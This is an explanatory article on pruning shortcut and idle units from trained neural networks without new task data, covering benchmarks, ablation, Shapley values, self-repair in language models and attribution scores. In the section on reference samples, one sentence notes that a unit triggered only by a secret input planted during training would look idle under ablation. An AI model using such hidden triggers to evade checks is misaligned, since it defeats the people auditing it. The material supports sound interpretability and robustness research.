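# Offline pruning of spurious features in trained neural networks without additional task data

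## What is being removed, and what counts as additional data?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph of a bird, into an output, such as the bird's name, by passing numbers through layers of simple computing elements called units. A unit can be a neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image) or an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another). A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input, and the weights are numbers that set how strongly each activation affects later layers. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. The weights normally stay fixed after that.

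Pruning means permanently setting weights or units to zero after training. Engineers have mostly pruned to make networks smaller and faster, so they look for parts that contribute little or nothing to the output. Pruning can also correct a network by removing parts that strongly affect the output but respond to spurious features, such as the scenery behind the bird in a bird classifier. Offline pruning attempts to do either without new examples of the task, using the weights, noise, inputs that the network generates or the old training data.

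### A bird classifier with three terms

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and its last layer adds up three activations:

score = 2 × shape + 3 × background + 0 × idle unit

Each activation is +1 or −1. Shape is +1 for a bird built like a waterbird and −1 for one built like a landbird. Background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The third unit varies between the two values in a way unrelated to birds. A positive score means "waterbird".

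| Photograph | Full score | Without the idle unit | Without background | Without shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +5 | +5 | +2 | +3 |
| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | +2 | −3 (wrong) |
| Landbird on water | +1 (wrong) | +1 (wrong) | −2 | +3 (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | −5 | −5 | −2 | −3 |

Deleting the idle unit does not change any of the network's outputs, while deleting the background term makes the network classify all four photographs correctly. Shape is a core feature, meaning that it remains a valid basis for the label when circumstances change. Background is a shortcut feature, which the network uses and which predicts the label in training but does not make the label correct.

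The last column shows that deleting the shape term, the only part of the classifier related to birds, changes every score but no classification, because the background term always outweighs it. Someone who pruned this network by checking that its answers stayed the same could therefore remove the shape term, which should be kept.

There is some experimental support for adding up separate terms. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave a trained bird classifier the bird alone, the background alone and the two combined. The sum of the scores for the bird and the background was a good approximation of the combined score.

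The example is misleading in that it gives each feature its own unit. A feature can also lie as a direction across many units, and one unit can respond to several features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines single units in a network that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the original malignant ones do, so the patch is a shortcut. Some units responded to the patch or to other irrelevant areas, and some to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch when there was one. Deleting one of these mixed units removes the core feature along with the shortcut. The evidence is a handful of heat maps, whose accuracy the researchers themselves question, but it is enough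 to show that removing a shortcut is not always the same as removing a unit.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more often, researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, was not one a human would rely on, or was harmful. For pruning, the word covers three different things.

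"Spurious" can mean idle: a unit is idle if removing it does not change the output on the inputs tested, as with the third term of the bird score.

A spurious feature can be a shortcut, where the correlation is real but something else accounts for it. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides predict brightness without causing it. Such correlations can be useful. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, note that sea in the background may help a classifier recognise a seagull. Whether the background counts as a shortcut to remove therefore depends on where people will use the classifier as well as on the network itself.

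A spurious feature can also be fitted noise, meaning a coincidence in the training sample. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, likewise divides spurious correlations into coincidental and confounded ones. For example, the bird classifier could have a fourth unit, with weight 4, that is +1 on a few particular training photographs of waterbirds on land and 0 on everything else. Those photographs would then score 2 − 3 + 4 = +3 and be classified correctly, but a new photograph of a waterbird on land would still score −1. A related case is false memories in associative networks, which are stable patterns that the network settles into although nobody stored them.

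Only the idle unit fits the description "not driving the output". The background term drives the output more than anything else in the network. The fitted unit drives it on the photographs it was fitted to but looks idle on all others, so the result depends on the reference sample, the inputs used to measure the effect of removal. Removing an idle unit should change nothing, whereas successfully removing a shortcut must change some answers. Pruning half a network without losing accuracy therefore shows that a method can find idle parts, but is no evidence that it can find shortcuts.

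### Four levels of data

"Without additional data" can mean several things, and methods that share the label differ a good deal in what they consult.

| Data level | What the method may consult | In the bird example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The trained weights and the network's structure | The numbers 2, 3 and 0 |
| Noise or generated inputs | Random inputs, or inputs made with the network itself | How far each unit moves the score on synthetic pictures |
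| Original training data | The examples and labels used in training | The photographs, including the few with mismatched scenery |
| New information | Held-out examples, bias labels or a person's judgement | Balanced photographs, or the statement "scenery does not count" |

A bias label marks which shortcut attribute an example has, such as "land background". It belongs in the bottom row even when someone adds it to an old training photograph, because the original labels did not include it.

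The bird score shows why the levels matter. If the same three weights are used to name the scenery instead of the bird, the classifier is right on all four kinds of photograph and the shape term becomes the spurious one, even though the values 2 and 3 are unchanged. Inspecting the weights can reveal a zero, but determining which of two working terms is illegitimate requires an outside assumption, such as that shortcuts tend to be simpler than core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this reversal by training real networks to name the background, which made the bird the shortcut. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 77.4%, compared with 93.1% when they removed the birds from the pictures. The original training data can help if some examples break the pattern, but identifying shortcuts from that data is hard even then.

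Hakemi and colleagues point out that the misbehaviour usually comes to light after deployment, often when the network is in the hands of a user for whom retraining on better data is costly or not feasible. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, who had earlier studied the skin-lesion network, make the same observation in *Out of spuriousity* (2024) and add a technical obstacle. Several repair methods rely on training examples that the network gets wrong, but a finished network with near-perfect training accuracy gets hardly any wrong. Collecting enough of them requires control over the training run.

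The data may also be unavailable. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, mentions that datasets from health care and criminal justice are difficult to make public because the stakes are high and the disparities politically sensitive. That remark concerns fairness benchmarks, but it also applies to a hospital that buys a diagnostic network. The hospital gets the weights but is unlikely to get the patient records of the hospitals where the developers collected their images.

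### The benchmarks and the worst group

Waterbirds is one of three test beds that recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of each type of bird appear on the matching background, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

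CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify whether the hair is blond, and gender is the shortcut attribute, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. This imbalance was already in the photographs, not created by pasting images together.

The third, CivilComments, consists of online comments that a classifier must sort into toxic and non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as "Black" or "Christian", which a network can wrongly learn to treat as a sign of toxicity. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) gives the size as 450,000 comments and describes the usual scoring, in which eight identities, each split into toxic and non-toxic, make 16 groups. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Some researchers, including Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) in *On the Unreasonable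 Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, merge all the identities into a single attribute, so CivilComments figures from different papers may not measure the same thing.

A group is a combination of label and shortcut attribute, for example "waterbird, land". Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group fares worst. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, write it as

WGA = min over groups g of Acc(f, D_g)

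where f is the trained network and D_g the test examples in group g. If 95% of photographs have matching scenery, the three-term bird classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real networks are less extreme, but the gap is large. Sagawa and colleagues measured 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group for Waterbirds after ordinary training, and 94.8% and 41.1% for CelebA. For CivilComments, *WILDS* gives 92.2% and 56.0%.

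Sagawa and colleagues' networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in their training pictures. The Waterbirds network fitted all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land but still misclassified four in ten new ones. When the researchers put a strong penalty on large weights, which limits how closely a network can fit individual examples, training accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7% while the training average stayed at 97.6%. The first network had most likely memorised many of its exceptions one by one. If so, a single biased network holds both shortcuts and fitted noise, and neither can be detected from its training accuracy.

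Computing worst-group accuracy requires bias labels. Kirichenko and colleagues remark that virtually all methods in this field use group-labelled data to choose their settings, including methods that train without such labels. A pruning method, whatever it is called, uses new information if it picks its threshold by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

### Core features in ordinarily trained networks

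Deleting a shortcut can help only if the network has also learned a better feature. If the bird classifier's weight on shape were zero, removing its background term would leave it with nothing to base its predictions on. Several earlier studies had suggested that real networks learn the easy feature and ignore the harder one.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by changing the test pictures but not the network. A network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test pictures and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. For a network trained on pictures in which the background always matched the bird, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The biased networks could recognise the birds nearly as well as the unbiased one, but the background overrode that ability in ordinary pictures.

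From this came last-layer retraining, which the three researchers call deep feature reweighting. One trains the network in the ordinary way, discards its final layer, freezes everything below, and fits a new final layer by logistic regression on a small set of examples in which every group is equally large. An added penalty pushes weights to exactly zero where they do not earn their keep. For Waterbirds the balanced set has about 500 pictures, against 2,048 activations to weigh. Their results, in per cent, were these:

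| Benchmark | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The average falls because removing the shortcut takes away a useful clue, and the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is nearly always right. The starting figure for Waterbirds also differs from the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues, although both teams used the same architecture. With small changes to the training settings, Kirichenko and colleagues got starting values from 24.1% to 76.5% and retrained values from 88.0% to 93.1%. Gains can therefore be compared within a paper, but hardly at all between papers.

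Retraining of this kind comes close to pruning. When Le and colleagues repeated it in their 2023 study, 65% of the final-layer weights ended at zero for Waterbirds and 96% for the skin lesions. But it also uses new information, and most of the benefit seems to come from that information. Hill and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and separately varied the balance between groups in the training set and the held-out set. Retraining the last layer tended to beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it brought no real gain when the two were equally imbalanced.

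Additional data can consist of new labels for existing examples. Kirichenko and colleagues also retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training set, which required only bias labels. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, achieving most of the gain from retraining on held-out data. On CivilComments it reached only 58.0%, barely above the accuracy before retraining.

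The headline numbers do not settle how far the finding about core features extends. The Waterbirds networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and many of the features they use to recognize birds may have come from that training. A network trained only on ImageNet scored 88.7% after its last layer was retrained. Without ImageNet training, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to only 53.9%. But on CelebA, which has over thirty times as many training pictures, retraining raised it from 39.8% to 85.0% for networks trained from scratch.

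A network may also learn little about the core feature if that feature is hard to learn and the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck, with the vehicle as the correct label and the digit as the shortcut. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of training images, they could still recover the vehicle from the network's activations with high accuracy. At 100%, accuracy was about the same as with a network trained only on the digits, which gave 61.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting the shortcut from such a network would leave it with almost no information about the vehicle.

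## How can one test whether a unit drives the output?

The direct test is to switch the unit off and run the network again. Researchers call this ablation. They replace the unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the input, leave every weight as it was, and measure how much worse the network does. For a unit u, a replacement value a and a set of inputs D,

ablation effect = average over x in D of [loss with u set to a − loss of the intact network]

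where the loss is a number that grows as the output moves away from a target. The formula leaves the target, the replacement value and the inputs open, and each of them can change the result.

The choice of target matters most for shortcuts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the intact network's own output as the target, so any change in behaviour counts as damage. This can identify idle units, but a working shortcut will appear important. In the three-term bird classifier, for example, deleting the background term counts as damage. Other studies use the correct labels, and by that measure the deletion can count as an improvement, but only if D includes photographs with misleading scenery.

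### Four replacement values

| Replacement | Value inserted | Needed to choose the value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean | The unit's average activation | A reference sample |
| Resample | The unit's activation on another, randomly chosen input | A reference sample |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | A reference sample and an optimisation run |

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a unit's value can do harm. It deletes the unit's information about the input, which is the effect the test is meant to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers by inserting a value that they process as if the input were different, or one that never occurred in training. None of the four replacements depends on the input, so they all delete the same information, and any difference between their effects comes from spoofing.

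The optimal constant gives the lowest effect of all such replacements, because the expected loss with a random replacement is an average of the losses for the constants it might take, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

The choice of replacement value makes a large difference in practice. Li and Janson ablated parts of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on indirect object identification, a task that involves completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling it and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

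Replacing a unit's output with its mean does not always do less damage than replacing it with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that the mean did significantly more damage in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Many units in such networks output exactly zero on many inputs, so zero may be closer to what the rest of the network usually receives. Using the optimal constant removes the need to guess which value is better, but finding it takes more computation. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that interpret networks, the search starts at the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent on the task's training examples.

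### A unit that always outputs 5

Suppose the last layer of a bird classifier computes

score = 3 × shape + 2 × u − 10

and the unit u outputs 5 whatever the photograph. Its contribution, 2 × 5, cancels the −10, which is the layer's bias (a fixed number added to the sum). Waterbirds score +3 and landbirds −3.

Setting u to zero changes the scores to −7 and −13. The classifier then labels every bird a landbird, which makes u appear essential. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5, so the scores stay the same, which shows that u doesn't help the classifier tell the birds apart. Resampling and the optimal constant give the same result as mean ablation.

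Pruning normally sets a unit to zero, so it would break this classifier even though u carries no information. The way out is to fold the constant into the bias:

new bias = old bias + weight × constant = −10 + 2 × 5 = 0

If a unit u has a constant activation, one can fold its contribution into the next layer's biases and delete u without changing any score. This works approximately for a unit whose activation varies a little. If the activation feeds straight into a weighted sum, folding in its mean and deleting the unit gives exactly the mean-ablated network, so the mean-ablation effect is the change caused by pruning the unit this way.

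### Two units that do the same job

Suppose that units a and b each output 1 for a waterbird's shape and 0 for a landbird's, and that the network answers "waterbird" when a + b exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit alone lowers the sum for a waterbird from 2 to 1, which is still above the threshold, so each unit's ablation effect on accuracy is zero. If both are removed, the network never answers "waterbird" and is right only half the time on a balanced set.

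Trained networks behave like this too. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) examines transformers, the type of network used in language models, on a sorting task. Ablating the components in one group one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1% on average, while ablating them all together reduced it by 43.8%. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), all five small transformers trained on a recall task held the same information in at least two components.

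Pruning from a list of single-unit effects is therefore unsafe. In *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017) switched off each neuron of small digit classifiers in turn, ranked the neurons by the change in error, and removed them in that order. Performance fell from the start, even though the ranking came from actual removals. When they re-ranked the remaining neurons after every removal, they could remove 40 to 70% of the neurons without retraining and with little loss of performance. In the example, testing b again after deleting a would show that b is now essential. The networks had only 100 neurons, and repeating the whole test after each deletion takes a lot of computation in large ones.

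### Shapley values

Another remedy is to measure a unit's contribution in many differently damaged versions of the network. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, was designed to divide a group's reward fairly among its members. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, apply it to units. Let N be the set of all units and V(S) the network's performance when only the units in S work. The value of unit i is

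φ_i = (1/|N|) × sum over all S without i of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(|N| − 1, |S|)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n. This is the same as switching the units on in random order and averaging the improvement at the moment when i comes on. It is the only division of the total that gives nothing to units that never make a difference, treats interchangeable units equally and adds up across performance measures.

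For the duplicate pair, performance is 50% with neither unit and 100% with either or both. The unit switched on first adds 50 points and the other adds none, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 25. Neither unit looks idle any more, which guards against deleting both, but the Shapley values do not show that one can be deleted safely if the other is kept.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of units, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders, stopped each run once the network's performance had collapsed, and spent most samples on units whose rank was still uncertain. They used mean ablation to score the 17,216 filters (channels) of Inception-v3, an image classifier. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. When they scored filters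 by importance to a single class, the Shapley ranking also found critical filters more effectively than removing filters one at a time.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the method to repair a network, which is closer to removing a shortcut. The network, trained on CelebA to classify gender, correctly classified only 54.7% of the black women in PPB, a set of faces with equal numbers from four combinations of gender and race. They deleted the filters that most reduced accuracy on PPB. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, while accuracy on CelebA fell slightly. They needed neither retraining nor the old training data, but they did need new data from PPB, which they used both to choose the filters and to measure the gain.

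### Memorisation and single directions

Fitted noise is harder to detect by testing single units, because a network may need many units to store it. Morcos and colleagues ablated growing numbers of units in random order and measured how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy on the training examples fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, than in networks trained on true labels.

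The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same structure and the same data, the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. This measure can be used to compare networks offline, but it does not identify which units to remove. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the correlation does not show whether robust networks rely less on shortcuts.

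Training methods can create duplicates as well. Dropout switches off random units during training, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a memorising network can become robust to this by copying information into several directions. Their networks trained on shuffled labels kept working until ablation had removed roughly the same fraction of units as dropout had in training, then failed quickly. Ghorbani and Zou trained a face classifier with half the filters dropped at each step. It still worked after losing almost half its filters, starting with the lowest-scoring, but failed when the 30 highest-scoring filters were removed.

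### Self-repair in language models

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum gives every possible next word a score called a logit. One can compare a component's direct effect, which is the amount it adds to the right word's logit, with its total effect, which is how far that logit falls when one ablates the component. The total effect ought to be at least as large, since ablation may also disturb later layers.

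McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that a language model with 7 billion parameters partly compensated for the ablation of most layers as it recalled facts. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which usually lower the logit of the top-ranked token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout cannot explain this, because the model's training did not use it.

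Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this effect when ablating individual attention heads on general text. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation. Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the running sum by its size. Removing a head often shrinks the sum, so the step scales up whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

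Normalisation can also make a component look more important than it is. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) studies networks that label each item in a sequence. In these networks, ablating a component also cut a path that other components shared through normalisation. The effect measured by ablation differed from the effect of retraining without the component by roughly a factor of ten.

One of two accounts of the rest of self-repair is that spare components take over when the main ones fail. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three attention heads in GPT-2 small that are mainly responsible for copying the right name. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the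 damage from removing each group separately.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components oppose a signal all the time, rather than switching on when its source is ablated. Ablating the source therefore removes their opposition too. Rushing and Nanda had described such a case, in which one component adds x and a later one subtracts 0.7x, so deleting the first lowers the total by only 0.3x. Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea by weakening and then reversing the signal in steps, in four language models that judged statements true or false. A dormant backup's response should stay flat and then jump, whereas the response of a component that always opposes the signal should change linearly. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a reliable linear response, 52 of them against the signal and 16 with it.

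Opposition of this kind also occurs in undamaged networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this cancellation is unlikely to explain its backup heads. But Ahmad and colleagues found seven heads in GPT-2 small that consistently opposed the signal, so the two accounts may describe some of the same heads.

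On either account, pruning cannot rely on a small ablation effect to show that a unit is idle. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score built from these can separate them. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once with the main heads removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This requires identifying the main heads first. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.941 at picking out the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact network.

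An ability can depend on a large group of heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Ablating the five clearest induction heads in each model destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this ability. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1% of it, while ablating 443 of the other heads destroyed 2.9%.

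A large model does not necessarily tolerate the damage that a small one does. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of 0.5 logits of damage to the heads that retrieve a name across models from the same family. The model with 410 million parameters compensated for all of the damage, but about 0.38 logits of harm remained in the one with 12 billion. Pruning heads showed the same trend.

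### Idle on which inputs?

An ablation effect is an average over a reference sample, so a unit found to be idle is only known to be idle on that sample. If a unit matters for one input in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such input (0.999 to the power of 1,000). A unit that responds only to a secret trigger planted during training would appear idle in almost any such test.

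Averaging can also hide an effect that is present in the sample. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 pictures of waterbirds on land, so a unit that only helps a network memorise them can change average training accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The same limit applies to a unit that detects the bird's shape but determines the answer only in those pictures. A threshold of 2 points would remove both the memorising unit, which fits noise, and the shape unit, which is a core feature.

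This helps explain a disagreement about units that respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues found that such units were no more important to the network's overall loss than other units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at classes separately and found units that mattered a lot for a few classes but little for overall accuracy. Likewise, when Ghorbani and Zou removed 40 filters from a network, it lost nearly all its ability to recognise one class, while its overall accuracy held. Reporting effects by class needs only the ordinary labels, unlike reporting them by group.

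### Features spread over many units

The shortcut may also be spread across many units. Suppose 100 units each carry the background signal with a weight of 0.03, in place of one unit with a weight of 3. A waterbird on land still scores 2 − 3 = −1. Deleting one background unit raises the score to −0.97, and the answer stays wrong until the 34th deletion brings the score to +0.02. All 100 units therefore appear to have no effect on accuracy when tested one at a time, although together they outweigh the bird signal.

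Units can also mix features, in which case deleting any one unit may not repair the classifier. For example, if u₁ = shape + background and u₂ = shape − background, the original score, 2 × shape + 3 × background, equals 2.5 × u₁ − 0.5 × u₂. Deleting u₂ leaves 2.5 × shape + 2.5 × background, which gives a tie whenever the background is misleading. Deleting u₁ leaves −0.5 × shape + 0.5 × background, which counts a waterbird's shape as evidence against a waterbird.

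Ablating the direction that carries the background works. Replacing both units with their average, (u₁ + u₂)/2, cancels the background and leaves 2 × shape, which classifies all four kinds of photograph correctly. But a network has a finite number of units and infinitely many directions to try. Choosing this direction requires knowing that u₁ and u₂ differ only in how the background affects them.

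## How well do attribution scores stand in for ablation?

Ablating units one at a time requires running the network once per unit. VGG-16, an image classifier used in many pruning studies, has 4,224 filters, so testing them all requires passing the same reference sample through the network 4,224 times. Attribution scores estimate every unit's contribution at once, from one forward and one backward pass.

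### Activation times gradient

The backward pass computes gradients, as it does in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's activation is the rate at which the loss changes when the activation rises slightly. Suppose a unit has activation a and gradient g. If the loss kept changing at that rate until the activation reached zero, then

effect of setting the unit to zero ≈ −a × g

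This is the start of a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its slope and curvature at a single point. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) ranks channels by the absolute value of a × g, averaged over a reference sample.

Mozer and Smolensky had used the same quantity in the late 1980s, in a method they named skeletonization. They imagined multiplying each unit's activation by a gate value of 1, and computed how fast the error would rise as that value began to fall. This rate is again −a × g. They removed the units with the lowest rates.

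In the three-term bird classifier, the estimate is exact when applied to the score instead of the loss, because the score is a sum of the three terms. For a waterbird on water, a × g is 2 for shape, 3 for background and 0 for the idle unit, and deleting any one term lowers the score by its value. Background, the shortcut, therefore ranks highest by both attribution and ablation.

With a real loss, the absolute value is essential. Training stops near a point where no small change to a weight lowers the average loss, so the gradients from different examples cancel. A unit's a × g equals the sum of weight × gradient over its outgoing weights, so its average over the training set is also close to zero, whether the unit is crucial or idle. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this cancellation. The resulting score measures how much a unit's influence on the loss varies between examples,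 which is not quite what ablation measures.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

If the slopes cancel, the next thing to look at is curvature. Gomez, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Sparse Networks Using Targeted Dropout*, write the expansion for deleting a set of weights as

change in loss ≈ −g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g holds the gradients, and d holds the value of each deleted weight and a zero for each weight that stays. H is the Hessian, a table with an entry for every pair of weights. H_ii is the curvature along weight i, or how fast the slope along that weight changes as it moves. The entry for two different weights is their cross-curvature, or how much moving one changes the slope along the other. At the end of training, the term with g is about zero, which leaves only the Hessian term.

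Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1989, ignores the cross-curvatures. The score of weight i is then

½ × H_ii × w_i²

so a large weight can be cheap to delete if the loss is flat in its direction. Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992) uses the whole table and also moves the remaining weights to where they best make up for the loss. With H⁻¹ as the inverse of the Hessian, deleting weight q costs

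w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

and the other weights change by −w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq times their entries in column q of H⁻¹.

Take two weights that both equal 1, with curvatures of 1 and a cross-curvature of 0.9:

| Deletion | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| One weight, the other stays at 1 (Brain Damage) | 0.5 |
| One weight, the other moves to 1.9 (Brain Surgeon) | 0.095 |
| Both weights, adding their Brain Damage scores | 1.0 |
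| Both weights, using the whole Hessian | 1.9 |

The high cross-curvature means that the two weights have nearly the same effect, so the loss depends mostly on their sum. Raising the remaining weight to 1.9 almost restores that sum, and the loss increases by ½ × (1² + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.095. The last two rows show the redundancy problem again, since deleting both weights increases the loss by nearly twice the sum of their separate scores.

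The full Hessian is too big to compute for large networks. VGG-16 has 138 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 19 quadrillion entries. Gomez and colleagues computed the full Hessian for a small classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with ten hidden units. Deleting the smallest 75% of the weights had a predicted effect of 0.121 on the loss, and accuracy fell from 38.1% to 26.1%. They trained a second network with dropout aimed at its smallest weights, which trains the remaining weights to work without them. The predicted effect for that network was 0.015, and accuracy stayed at 40.1%. The expansion gave a larger predicted effect for the network that pruning damaged, but two small networks are a weak test.

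### Saturation

A Taylor expansion approximates the loss near the network's current state, but deleting a unit is a large change. Its estimate of the effect of deletion is very inaccurate when the loss is flat near that state and steep further away.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two birds, and one unit supplies the entire 7-logit margin in favour of the correct one. The classifier gives that bird a probability of 99.9%, with a loss of 0.0009. Removing the unit makes both birds equally likely and raises the loss to 0.693. The loss gradient with respect to the margin is only −0.0009 at a margin of 7, so the first-order estimate of the increase is 7 × 0.0009 = 0.006, less than a hundredth of the true increase. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.029, which is still only 1/24 of the true increase.

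Trained networks usually make confident predictions on their training data. Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds network fitted almost all its training images, including the birds on mismatched backgrounds. In such a network, a loss-based score comes largely from the few examples it predicts with low confidence, so the units behind its confident predictions can appear unimportant.

Integrated Gradients, a method by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), replaces the single gradient with an average along a path from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual value x:

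IG(x) = (x − x′) × average gradient between x′ and x

When this method is applied to the unit above, with zero as the baseline, the slopes along the path add up to the true change of 0.692. It requires more computation, and *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) used 20 steps per picture. The paper ran the path through the network's input, as the method's inventors intended, and then read off values for the units inside. In deep networks the gradients along such a path are noisy, and Integrated Gradients was not a good guide to pruning in the paper's experiments, even though it gives the correct change for the single unit above.

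### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A different approach is to divide up the output that the network actually produced. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to show which parts of a picture led to a classification. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), in *Pruning by Explaining*, turned it into a pruning score. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on a reference example and record all activations.
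2. Give the output for the correct class a relevance of 1 and every other output 0.
3. Let each unit hand its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed.
4. Repeat this layer by layer down to the input. The total in each layer stays at 1.
5. Add up the relevance within each channel, average it over the reference sample and delete the channels with the lowest averages.

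The rule for the third step is

R_i = sum over j of [(a_i × w_ij)⁺ / sum over i′ of (a_i′ × w_i′j)⁺] × R_j

where i is a unit in the lower layer, j a unit in the layer above, w_ij the weight between them, and ⁺ means that negative contributions count as zero. Other versions of LRP keep the negative contributions, and add a tiny number ε to the denominator so that it can't reach zero.

For a waterbird on water, the bird classifier's shape and background terms contribute 2 and 3, so they receive relevances of 0.4 and 0.6. If two lower units, responding to blue and to ripples, had contributed to the background unit in the ratio 2 to 1, they would receive 0.4 and 0.2 of its 0.6. For a waterbird on land, the background argues against the right answer and all the relevance goes to the shape. The averages depend on how common each kind of photograph is:

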